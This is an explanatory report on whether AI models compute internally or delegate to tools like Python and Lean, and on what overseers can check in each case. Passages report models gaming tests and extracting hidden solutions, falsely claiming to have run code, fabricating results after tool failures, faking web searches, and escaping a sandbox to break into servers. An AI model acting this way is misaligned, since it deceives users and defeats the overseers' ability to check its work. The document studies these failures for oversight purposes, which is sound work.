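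The standard way to factor a large number is to find two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by it. For 91, the squares 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference is 91, which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a 270-digit number, finding suitable squares requires a huge search, which many processors can share, and then solving a very large system of linear equations.

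*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. Claude did not invent the method or carry out the search. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs at a time. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's post, identifies the software as CADO-NFS. It adds that Claude also managed the jobs, which ran on up to 2,048 GPUs in the gaps between other work, and that the algorithm itself did not become meaningfully faster.

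By a rough estimate, a model would take about a million years to write out this computation. Thirty GPU-years is about 950 million seconds. If each GPU did only a billion useful operations a second, which is very low for such a chip, the total would be about 10¹⁸ operations. The estimate assumes the model writes one token per operation at Percepta's 30,000 tokens a second.

Even checking the answer takes a lot of work without a tool. Multiplying the two primes by the school method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, compared with 400 for the longest multiplications in Mohsenvand's tests. One line of Python can multiply the primes and compare the product with RSA-896.

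### A proof and its checker

In mathematics, the model can do the hard part itself and have an outside program check it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that, in finite time, a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. This settled one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) mentions a controversy over who deserves the credit.

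OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to the proof in two forms, a paper for mathematicians and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Three systems contributed:

1. AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model found the argument. This took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.
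2. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, translated the argument into Lean. Translation and checking together took another 17 hours.
3. The Lean program checked that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps already proved.

A one-line theorem shows what the checker does:

`example : 4817 * 6392 = 30790264 := rfl`

The last word means that both sides compute to the same value. Lean multiplies, confirms this, and accepts the theorem. If the last digit were a 5, Lean would reject it. A proof about fluids consists mostly of inequalities and logical deductions. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but the models had to supply the rest.

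The model therefore delegated to Lean the work that must be exact over a very long sequence of steps. A language model could also check a proof, but it could miss a mistake. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every line, and anyone can download the files and rerun the check without trusting the model that wrote them. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, describes the formal proof as the neglected half of the announcement.

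Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved. If GPT-6 Astra had mistranslated a definition and proved something easier, Lean would have accepted that proof too. A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof.

### Why records are a poor sample

In both cases an outside program did the long exact work, but these cases don't show how often models calculate without tools. People wrote about them because they succeeded at something hard, while nobody reports a chatbot calculating a tip internally. A job that takes 30 GPU-years has to run outside the model, and a proof of a famous problem justifies the effort of a formal check.

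The answer also depends on whether one counts calculations or steps. Suppose that in one day a model does 990 calculations unaided, each as simple as 3 + 5, and sends ten to Python, each with a million steps. The model has done 99 per cent of the calculations, but Python has done 99.99 per cent of the steps, so a supporter of either forecast could cite that day as evidence.

A fair measurement would start from a random sample of ordinary sessions in which the model had access to an interpreter. For each calculation, researchers would record its size, the route the model used and whether the answer was right. The companies that run the models are best placed to do this because they have the sessions.

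### The price of a token

Without such data, the amount of computation each route needs gives some idea of which would be sensible. To produce one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the parameters in that part are the active ones.) A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, ignoring the extra work of looking back over a long text.

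Every route ends with the model writing the answer, so only the extra tokens matter:

- An immediate answer has none.
- A tool call of 60 tokens takes 60 × 2 × 10¹¹, or about 10¹³ operations.
- A thousand tokens of written arithmetic take about 2 × 10¹⁴.

The written arithmetic takes about 17 times as much compute as the call. Python itself uses very little by comparison, about 10⁸ instructions to start and a few more for the multiplication.

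The model must also read a description of the tool before the call and the result afterward. Reading a 300-token description takes 6 × 10¹³ operations, five times as many as the call itself. But the software can store the processed description and reuse it, so the model needs to process it only once, even in a long conversation.

Tool calls used to take many more tokens. Wang and colleagues compared how many tokens methods from 2023 and 2024 used and how they affected accuracy. Toolformer used 421 tokens per mathematics problem and raised accuracy by 30.4 points. On questions in several languages, it used 274 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. (The column heading gives these figures in millions, but the text describes them as tokens per example, which is the only plausible reading.) Other methods had the model write its own tools first. CREATOR, one such method, used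 about 5,100 tokens per mathematics problem and raised accuracy by 4.5 points, while TroVE, another, used about 1,800 and raised it by 21.

Part of Toolformer's computation went to processing worked examples in the prompt. Models now learn the tool-call format in training, so a harness can omit such examples. Toolformer's model had only 6.7 billion parameters, so its 421 tokens took about 6 × 10¹² operations, about half as many as a 60-token call by a model with 100 billion active parameters.

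### The wait for an answer

A tool call also makes the model wait. The delay varies so much between systems that there is no standard figure, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The table below assumes half a second per call, a model that writes 100 tokens a second, about 15 tokens per line of working, and numbers that the user has typed into the conversation. The token counts are estimates and leave out the final answer.

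| Calculation | Written working | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 10 tokens, 0.1 s | 60 tokens, 1.1 s |
| 4,817 × 6,392 | 100 tokens, 1 s | 60 tokens, 1.1 s |
| Product of two 20-digit numbers | 1,000 tokens, 10 s | 75 tokens, 1.3 s |
| Sum of two 1,000-digit numbers | 5,000 tokens, 50 s | 730 tokens, 7.8 s |
| A check on every number up to ten million | 200 million tokens, 23 days | 60 tokens, about 2 s |

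On these assumptions, working out 4,817 × 6,392 in writing takes almost exactly as many tokens as calling Python. For much larger calculations the call is shorter, but how much shorter depends on the kind of calculation. To add two long numbers, the model must first copy them into its code, and the copying grows as fast as the written sum would, so the call is never more than about 7.5 times shorter. Written multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length, so the call's advantage keeps increasing. If the numbers are already in a file, the call needs about 60 tokens whatever their length.

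Answering immediately is always the cheapest route, so whether a tool call is worth paying for depends on what a mistake would cost. GPT-5.5 got 1.5 per cent of four-digit products wrong when it had to answer at once. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, a 60-token call costs 0.06 cents. If the call always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when a wrong answer would cost more than 0.06 ÷ 0.015 = 4 cents. For Claude Opus 4.6, which got 34.3 per cent wrong, the threshold is about 0.2 cents. The call is therefore worth the money for nearly any multiplication that someone relies on, even with a model that is usually right.

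Written arithmetic is therefore useful only for sums that the model can't do at once but that aren't worth a call. In practice the choice is less clear, because models also write to work out what to calculate. Lin and Xu's model typically wrote about 4,000 tokens before it first called Python, nearly 70 times the length of a call, so on hard problems the call itself adds little to the total length.

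### Faster models can wait less

The border moves as models get faster. If a model writes s tokens a second and a call takes d seconds on top of its 60 tokens, written working is quicker as long as it is shorter than

60 + s × d tokens.

With s = 100 and d = 0.5, the limit is 110 tokens. If the model writes 1,000 tokens a second and the delay stays the same, the limit rises to 560, because the model could write 500 tokens during the wait. Faster writing therefore favors absorption even if models don't become more accurate. An interpreter inside the model would remove the wait, but it would run programs far more slowly than a processor does.

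Engineers can reduce the delay as well. With a script that makes 100 calls, like the one that sorted GitHub issues, the model waits once instead of 100 times. An interpreter that runs next to the model may return a result in milliseconds. For a user who pays by the token, the delay doesn't matter, so the limit can be measured in operations alone and stays at about 60 tokens however fast the model is.

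### Extra fields in a correct call

These estimates assume that the model writes its calls correctly. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) reported that two new Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes called Pi's editing tool in the wrong format, while older Claude models did not. The tool takes a list of edits, each with the old text and the new text. The new models added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the call. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old text and new text were correct to the last character.

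The fault depended heavily on the conversation. A simple request to edit a file never produced it. When Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 per cent of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate.

Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, silently repairs many malformed calls, for example by dropping unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar harness, a slightly wrong call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training doesn't discourage the error. The models may also become specialized to Claude Code's format and handle others less well. This explanation fits what he saw, but he had no access to the training and presents it as a hypothesis.

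If he is right, better training can make a model worse at using unfamiliar tools. That would weaken one advantage of delegation, that a model can pick up any tool from a short description.

The software that picks each token can reliably prevent format errors by excluding tokens that would break the rules. If only two field names are legal, the model cannot write a third. When Ronacher switched on Anthropic's version of this, the failures stopped in his tests. But it can't catch a well-formed call with the wrong contents, such as 6329 for 6392. An invented field does less harm than a wrong value, because the harness detects it and the model tries again. If one call in five fails, independently of the others, the model needs 1.25 attempts on average.

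### Calls to tools that are not there

A model can also call a tool that nobody has given it. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 296 questions that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a named village. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to admit that the necessary tool is missing. Another language model judged whether each answer invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

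They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to use tools by reinforcement learning. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call and the other did not:

| Version | Wrong with no tool | Wrong with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

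Training on school mathematics without any tools also made the model invent tools more often. The version trained with reasoning followed instructions almost as well as before and did better on a standard test of real tool calls, so a developer who looked only at the usual benchmarks would have seen an improvement.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version with reasoning also learned the training task much better, as the last column shows. It may invent more tools because it learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the versions at the same score.

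The effect is also much smaller in newer models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. When no tools were available, switching reasoning on raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B made up a tool from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent. That is a rise from 12 questions to 16, which could be chance. For Qwen3-32B the rate rose from 5.1 to 8.8 per cent. Both models did far worse when they had an irrelevant tool, which they used on 36 to 57 per cent of questions.

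None of these questions was a calculation that the model could have done itself. In arithmetic, an invented call can hide which route the model took. If a model without an interpreter writes a line of Python and then writes the output itself, the number looks like the result of a program but is the model's own immediate answer. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a model that they had fine-tuned only on examples with Python. A harness that stops the model at the end of each call, as Meijer describes, can prevent this when the call is in the proper format, but not when the model writes the made-up program as ordinary text.

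### Learning when to call

Whether a model calls a tool depends mainly on what its training rewarded. *Toolformer* selects calls for their usefulness but doesn't account for most of the resources they use. *ToolOrchestra* rewards efficiency as well as correct answers.

Such training could, for example, give the model 1 point for a right answer and subtract 0.01 for each tool call. A call would then increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. For GPT-5.5, a four-digit product would just meet this threshold, since a call could remove an error rate of 1.5 per cent, but the sum 3 + 5 would not. The model doesn't need to be able to state its own error rate, because training adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives over thousands of problems.

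The details of the training method can stop this from working. A penalty for calls could make training collapse, as Lin and Xu's first bonus for early calls did. When all the attempts at a problem are right, the 0.01 penalty would count as much as a mistake normally does, so it would no longer set the threshold. Lin and Xu's fix should work here too.

Training also has to include problems where calling a tool is the wrong choice, because a model that always has a suitable tool never learns what to do without one. Cheng and colleagues recovered most of their model's lost ability to work without Python by mixing text-only examples into the training. Yin and colleagues tried two other remedies. Telling the model in the prompt not to invent tools helped only slightly. Training it on pairs of better and worse responses helped more but made it noticeably worse at its tasks. They call this trade-off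 fundamental, but testing two remedies is not enough to show that.

No fixed threshold for calling a tool suits every use, because the consequences of a mistake and the length of the delay vary. The same delay is worth accepting for a tax return but not for splitting a restaurant bill. The model can often infer from the conversation how much accuracy matters, but it can't account for a sandbox that takes five seconds to start unless the harness supplies that information.

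## Capability and oversight if the work is delegated

A model that delegates its calculations can do more when someone gives it better tools, even if its weights never change. Claude needed about 30 GPU-years of outside computation to factor RSA-896. Without tools, the same model could have explained the method but not carried it out.

A model loses the capability it gains from a tool when it loses access to that tool. Cheng and colleagues' larger model, for example, solved some of the APEX problems with Python but none without it.

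A developer can limit a model that delegates calculation by switching off its tools, which takes minutes. Removing a skill from the weights takes more training and may not fully work. But switching off tools only works while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads open weights can attach their own tools.

### What a calculator was worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains by how much more training computation a developer would need to get the same improvement without the tool. If a model trained with computation C does as well with a tool as a model trained with C′ does without one, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

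Toolformer, which could use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about mathematics, facts and dates. Training Toolformer had taken about 1.5 × 10²² operations and training GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, so the tools gave a gain equivalent to more than 20 times the training computation. Teaching Toolformer to use them took about 0.1 per cent of its original training computation. It did not improve significantly on translation, although it had a translation tool.

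The figure of 20 is rough because Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different model families, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no unaided model can do, such as reading a file, because no amount of training would make up for the missing access. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5.5 gets 98.5 per cent of four-digit products right without a calculator, so a calculator could add at most 1.5 points on that test.

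Their advice on safety testing has held up better. They argued that evaluators should test a model for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better enhancement later. They also suggested a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of capability that causes concern.

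### Testing a model together with its tools

European rules now include a version of this advice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. The Commission says the chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying legal rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

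Companies that sign the code agree to test their models in a way that brings out their full capabilities, for example by adapting the tools and software around the model. The tests must bring out at least as much as the relevant misusers could. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, including its access to tools.

The code lists the ability to use tools and access to tools as separate sources of risk. A model that can write database queries has the ability even when no database is connected, and connecting one changes only its access. The code also gives access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require a company to update its risk report. A new tool can therefore trigger a full risk assessment even if the model's weights haven't changed. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

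These requirements depend on what the company knows. It has to consider the uses it plans and the uses of similar models it has heard of. The requirements don't cover a tool that someone outside the company builds after the release, which is a good reason to keep a safety buffer as well.

Tools also make tests harder to interpret, because they give a model more ways to cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

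### What an overseer can check

When a model calls a tool, the harness can record the exact request and reply. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 33,583 runs by 13 AI agents that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. He used the logs to repeat every successful call whose result depended only on its inputs, 10,396 in all, and got the same result each time, apart from the dates in some forecasts. Nobody can check an unaided model's immediate answer this way, because running the model again only produces another answer.

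The calendar calls could not be repeated like this. Several agents were changing the same calendar at once, so the result of a call depended on when it ran. The result of a web search or a live price lookup also depends on when it runs. An overseer who wants to check such a call later has to save the reply as well as the request.

Logs also let researchers count mistakes across many runs. *StateMirror* (2026) searched 80,036 runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, about one for every eight runs. The harness rejected about half of them, and the rest failed when they ran. The count excludes calls that ran without an error but rested on a wrong assumption, so the true number is probably higher.

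Permissions limit what a tool call can do. An agent adding up a column in a sales file needs to read the file and run a program, but it doesn't need to change the file or connect to the internet. If the harness gives it a read-only copy in a sandbox without a network connection, a faulty program can produce a wrong total but can't delete the sales records or send them to anyone. As long as the sandbox works, this limit holds regardless of why the model made the call.

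Some results are also easy to check without trusting the model. Lean can check proofs, and a single multiplication can check the factors of RSA-896. In the sorting puzzles, anyone can check a proposed series of swaps by carrying them out, but showing that no shorter series exists takes a separate argument. In the row 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, three pairs are in the wrong order: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 4 and 2. A swap of neighbours can correct only one pair, so at least three swaps are necessary.

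Many problems have no such simple argument. A program can quickly add up the length of a delivery route, but showing that no other route is shorter may take as much work as finding the route. In that case the overseer has to rely on the solver, or on a certificate from the solver that a simpler program can check.

### The right answer for the wrong city

A log records what the model asked for, which may not be what the user wanted. To test how much damage one wrong detail does, Gurram changed one value in a model's first tool call to another that the tool would accept, such as London to Manchester, and let the run continue. He compared 1,085 such runs with normal runs of the same task by the same model.

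The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. The initial share was high partly because the prompt didn't tell the models exactly how to write the calls. Among the pairs in which the altered run called a tool without any error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. In these cases, the weather tool worked correctly but returned results for the wrong city.

Gurram also had three language models judge the answers, and by their majority verdict the altered value raised the error rate by only 2.5 points. The judges could compare each answer only with a description of the task, and a temperature for Manchester looks just as plausible as one for London. An overseer therefore can't rely on the final answer alone and has to compare the logged call with the user's request.

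A log also doesn't show why a model made a call. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser and used it as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The company attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial browser use, according to an OpenAI text quoted by a forum user, Jayjader. This behaviour accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release. A check that only counted browser calls would have missed it. OpenAI later included it in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model's written reasoning may help explain a call, if that reasoning is accurate.

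A model can also write code much faster than people can review it. If a line takes about ten tokens, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 36,000 lines in an hour. A careful reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 90 hours to read them. People can inspect any line, but they won't inspect most of them. Reviewers can read a random sample, have programs test the rest, or concentrate on the calls that change something. Another language model can also read the code, though it may miss the same problems as the first.

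### Claims to have run code

A user who sees only the conversation may not know whether a program ran. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model said it had used Python to generate and test a large prime number. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake. The version OpenAI released could run Python, so such a claim could be true, but a user would still need the log to check it.

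*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identifies four conversations in which a model gave users invented output as the result of running code. It also points out that users can't tell from a correct answer how the model got it. Some users typed in trivial sums, perhaps to see how the model worked, but a model gets such sums right with or without a program.

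Newer measurements show that the rate depends heavily on the harness. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5 per cent of Gurram's runs. The main cause was that the harness didn't stop the model at the end of a call, so the model could write the call and a final answer in one go. The harness then accepted the answer and never ran the call, a mistake that Meijer's closing bracket prevents.

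Such answers can fool people. Three annotators marked a sample of the runs, again with only a description of each task to go by. In eight runs, at least two of the annotators accepted a plausible result from an agent that had not run any tool.

A model can also call a tool properly, get nothing useful back and make up the answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for refusing. The way the tool failed made a huge difference:

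| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0.0% |
| "OK", but the reply broke off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but the necessary field was missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but the data were out of date | 18.6% |
| "OK", but the value was garbled | 23.3% |
| "OK", but the value was blacked out | 45.3% |

"Dishonest" is too strong a word for some of these answers, such as one that repeats a garbled value and reports a balance of "#Zx!!", which would deceive almost no one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, although three other models made the same kind of mistake.

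For calculation, the results are fairly reassuring. When a Python program crashes, it normally returns an error message, and this model never misled the user after one. The danger is a program that finishes normally but prints nothing or prints a value that makes no sense. Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

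In all these cases the best evidence is a log that the harness writes. The log is good evidence only if the model can't change it, so it should be stored where the model's commands can't reach it.

### Tools that want to be agents

So far the tools have mostly calculated or looked things up. But the same mechanism can send an email, move money or delete a database, where a mistake has consequences before anyone reads the log. Sandboxes can fail too. Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped one during a test and broke into another company's servers.

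People argued about whether AI should be able to act long before language models could call tools. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", in which the AI itself is the tool and a person acts on its output. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the driver decides whether to take it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, including services that develop new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system is a typical example. Drexler thought people could build agents with open-ended goals with such services, but would have little reason to, because the services could do the same work.

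Two of his arguments apply to delegation. The first is that restricting the information and resources that enter a system limits what it can do, even if nobody understands its inner workings. A sandbox is based on the same principle. The second is that giving a system external capabilities can limit the ones it develops internally. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this depended on the training. The model they fine-tuned only on Python examples lost unaided skill, but their final models kept it. A developer who wanted a model to stay dependent on a tool would have to aim for that in training.

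The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against Karnofsky's proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. His economic argument is that a person who approves every action slows the system down. If the person accounts for half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. As the AI gets faster, removing the person becomes more attractive. The person may also stop being useful. In chess competitions for teams of humans and computers, he writes, the humans at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

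Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which outside software to use. It can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a system that can't act, provided it has enough data to learn when to stop. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Yin and colleagues found that their small model made up tools that weren't available.

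*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the AI do the work, since the AI is itself one of those resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simpler reason to expect agents: companies are building them because customers want them.

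On that point Gwern turned out to be right. Coding agents are successful products, and they act as well as advise. Drexler's picture also describes part of what people have built, since these agents do much of their work by calling bounded services such as Python, Lean or a weather model. In a passage that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, Drexler writes that the importance of the danger from agents is "assumed, not debated". His report also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

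Gwern's argument is weaker against a system that separates calculating from acting. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls that take 1.1 seconds each, and a person needs ten seconds to approve one. Without approvals, the calls take 110 seconds. If the person approves every call, the total is 1,110 seconds, about ten times as long, and the company running the agent has a strong reason to drop the approvals. But if 90 of the calls only calculate or read files in a sandbox, the person needs to approve only the other ten, and the total is 210 seconds.

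Harnesses can make this separation only if they can distinguish the two kinds of call. That is easy when each tool does one thing, but much harder with a shell, where a single line can add up a column in a file and then delete the file.

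## Capability and oversight if the work is absorbed

An agent that could add up a column of figures internally would not need a shell to do it. A tool that only reads files and can't delete them would be enough, so developers could give the agent fewer permissions. But permissions can't restrict calculation inside the model, because no harness setting can stop GPT-5.5 from multiplying two four-digit numbers.

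### A skill that travels with the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights also has the skills the model has absorbed. These skills work on a computer with no internet connection, and they remain when a developer switches off every tool. Retraining may remove a skill, but it doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

Safety testing becomes easier in one respect if models calculate internally. When a model relies on tools, evaluators who test it without them learn little about what it could do with a better tool. The more calculation a model has absorbed, the more of its ability evaluators see when they test it alone, and the less a new tool is likely to change the result. The result is still only a lower bound on what the model could do with tools, because some jobs, such as factoring RSA-896, will need outside machines.

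It makes sense to run such a test both with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half as many of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing any steps for a person to read as it could with written reasoning.

### Why readable steps are useful

When a model calculates without an external tool, a person can in principle read any steps it writes out, but the intermediate results within its layers are lists of numbers. Researchers needed a lot of work to decode these lists even for two-digit sums, and Claude's own explanation of how it adds was wrong.

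*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on a 2025 argument by Korbak and colleagues for keeping reasoning readable. If a task takes more dependent steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write some of its reasoning down. It learned to write from human text, so its words usually mean what they would mean to a person. A monitor, usually another language model, can therefore read the reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour.

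Some evidence suggests that models are easier to oversee when they reason in writing. In a 2025 study cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning. The models struggled to do these tasks without a monitor noticing. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

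The argument doesn't apply to tasks that a model can complete in a single pass. The model may still write out its reasoning for these, but it doesn't need to, and training could change this behavior.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model could do without writing. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and mark the points that a person can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through a readable point. Operations that run side by side don't add to it.

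Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply the input by a weight, apply a simple function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply four values by weights, add them up, apply the function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights, add them up | 1 + 2 = 3 |
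| Whole network | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes only two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

Now suppose that this network runs three times, and each run starts from the output of the last:

| What passes between runs | Longest path | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Readable tokens | input → 9 steps → token → 9 steps → token → 9 steps → answer | 9 |
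| Hidden numbers | input → 9 steps → numbers → 9 steps → numbers → 9 steps → answer | 27 |

The exact definition uses the shallowest circuit of limited size that computes the same function as the network. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any network and make it look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so researchers calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20.

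### Which points count as readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety group Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule instead in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under the rule, an output is readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images. It no longer counts as readable if developers have since added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. A company can apply the rule before training, because it depends only on the model's design, its training plan and how the company intends to run it.

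For an ordinary transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and 256,000 tokens of text would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 8,700. If it passed its hidden state from one step to the next for 1,000 steps, the depth would be 8.7 million. These figures are not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's, because Sheffield and colleagues allow more complicated operations to count as one step. They get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490.

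Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the rule are debatable. For example, reasoning that turns into gibberish during training still counts as readable, so a model can have a low depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow. They count it as readable because nobody can tell before training how legible the text will stay. They also worry that requiring legible text would lead companies to train the reasoning to look tidy, which could make it less honest.

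Outside programs don't count towards the depth either. Sending a million-step calculation to Python leaves a model's depth unchanged, while doing it in the hidden state makes the depth much greater. Excluding a tool's steps is reasonable when the program is on record, but less so when the tool is another neural network that returns only a result.

A model can also learn to fit more steps into one pass without gaining layers. For example, the same two-layer network in Bai and colleagues' work went from failing at multiplication to mastering it. Depth therefore only limits how much a model could compute unseen, and can't be used to measure how much it does.

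Sheffield and colleagues estimate from the trend in open models that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Ward and colleagues found that the time horizon without written reasoning doubled about once a year. The leading companies keep the depth of their models secret, but if it has grown about as fast as in open models, most of the gain in time horizon came from better use of the depth that models already had.

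### 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times

Whether a person can follow the work of DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, depends on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another. Between steps it passes on the current draft and, for each position in the block, a list of numbers that a person can't read directly.

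Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared its depth with that of the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. The model normally stops after 12 to 16, which makes its depth about a third as large.

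To find out whether the steps are readable, Engels and colleagues restricted the hidden numbers to information about likely tokens. When they kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3 per cent, it did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and coding. They then examined these tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text, so most of the hidden information was just a guess at that text.

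In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 was necessary to the calculation but didn't appear in the answer, so an overseer could see it only by saving the drafts as well as the finished text.

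Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers one block at a time and, like an ordinary model, can read what it has already written before it continues.

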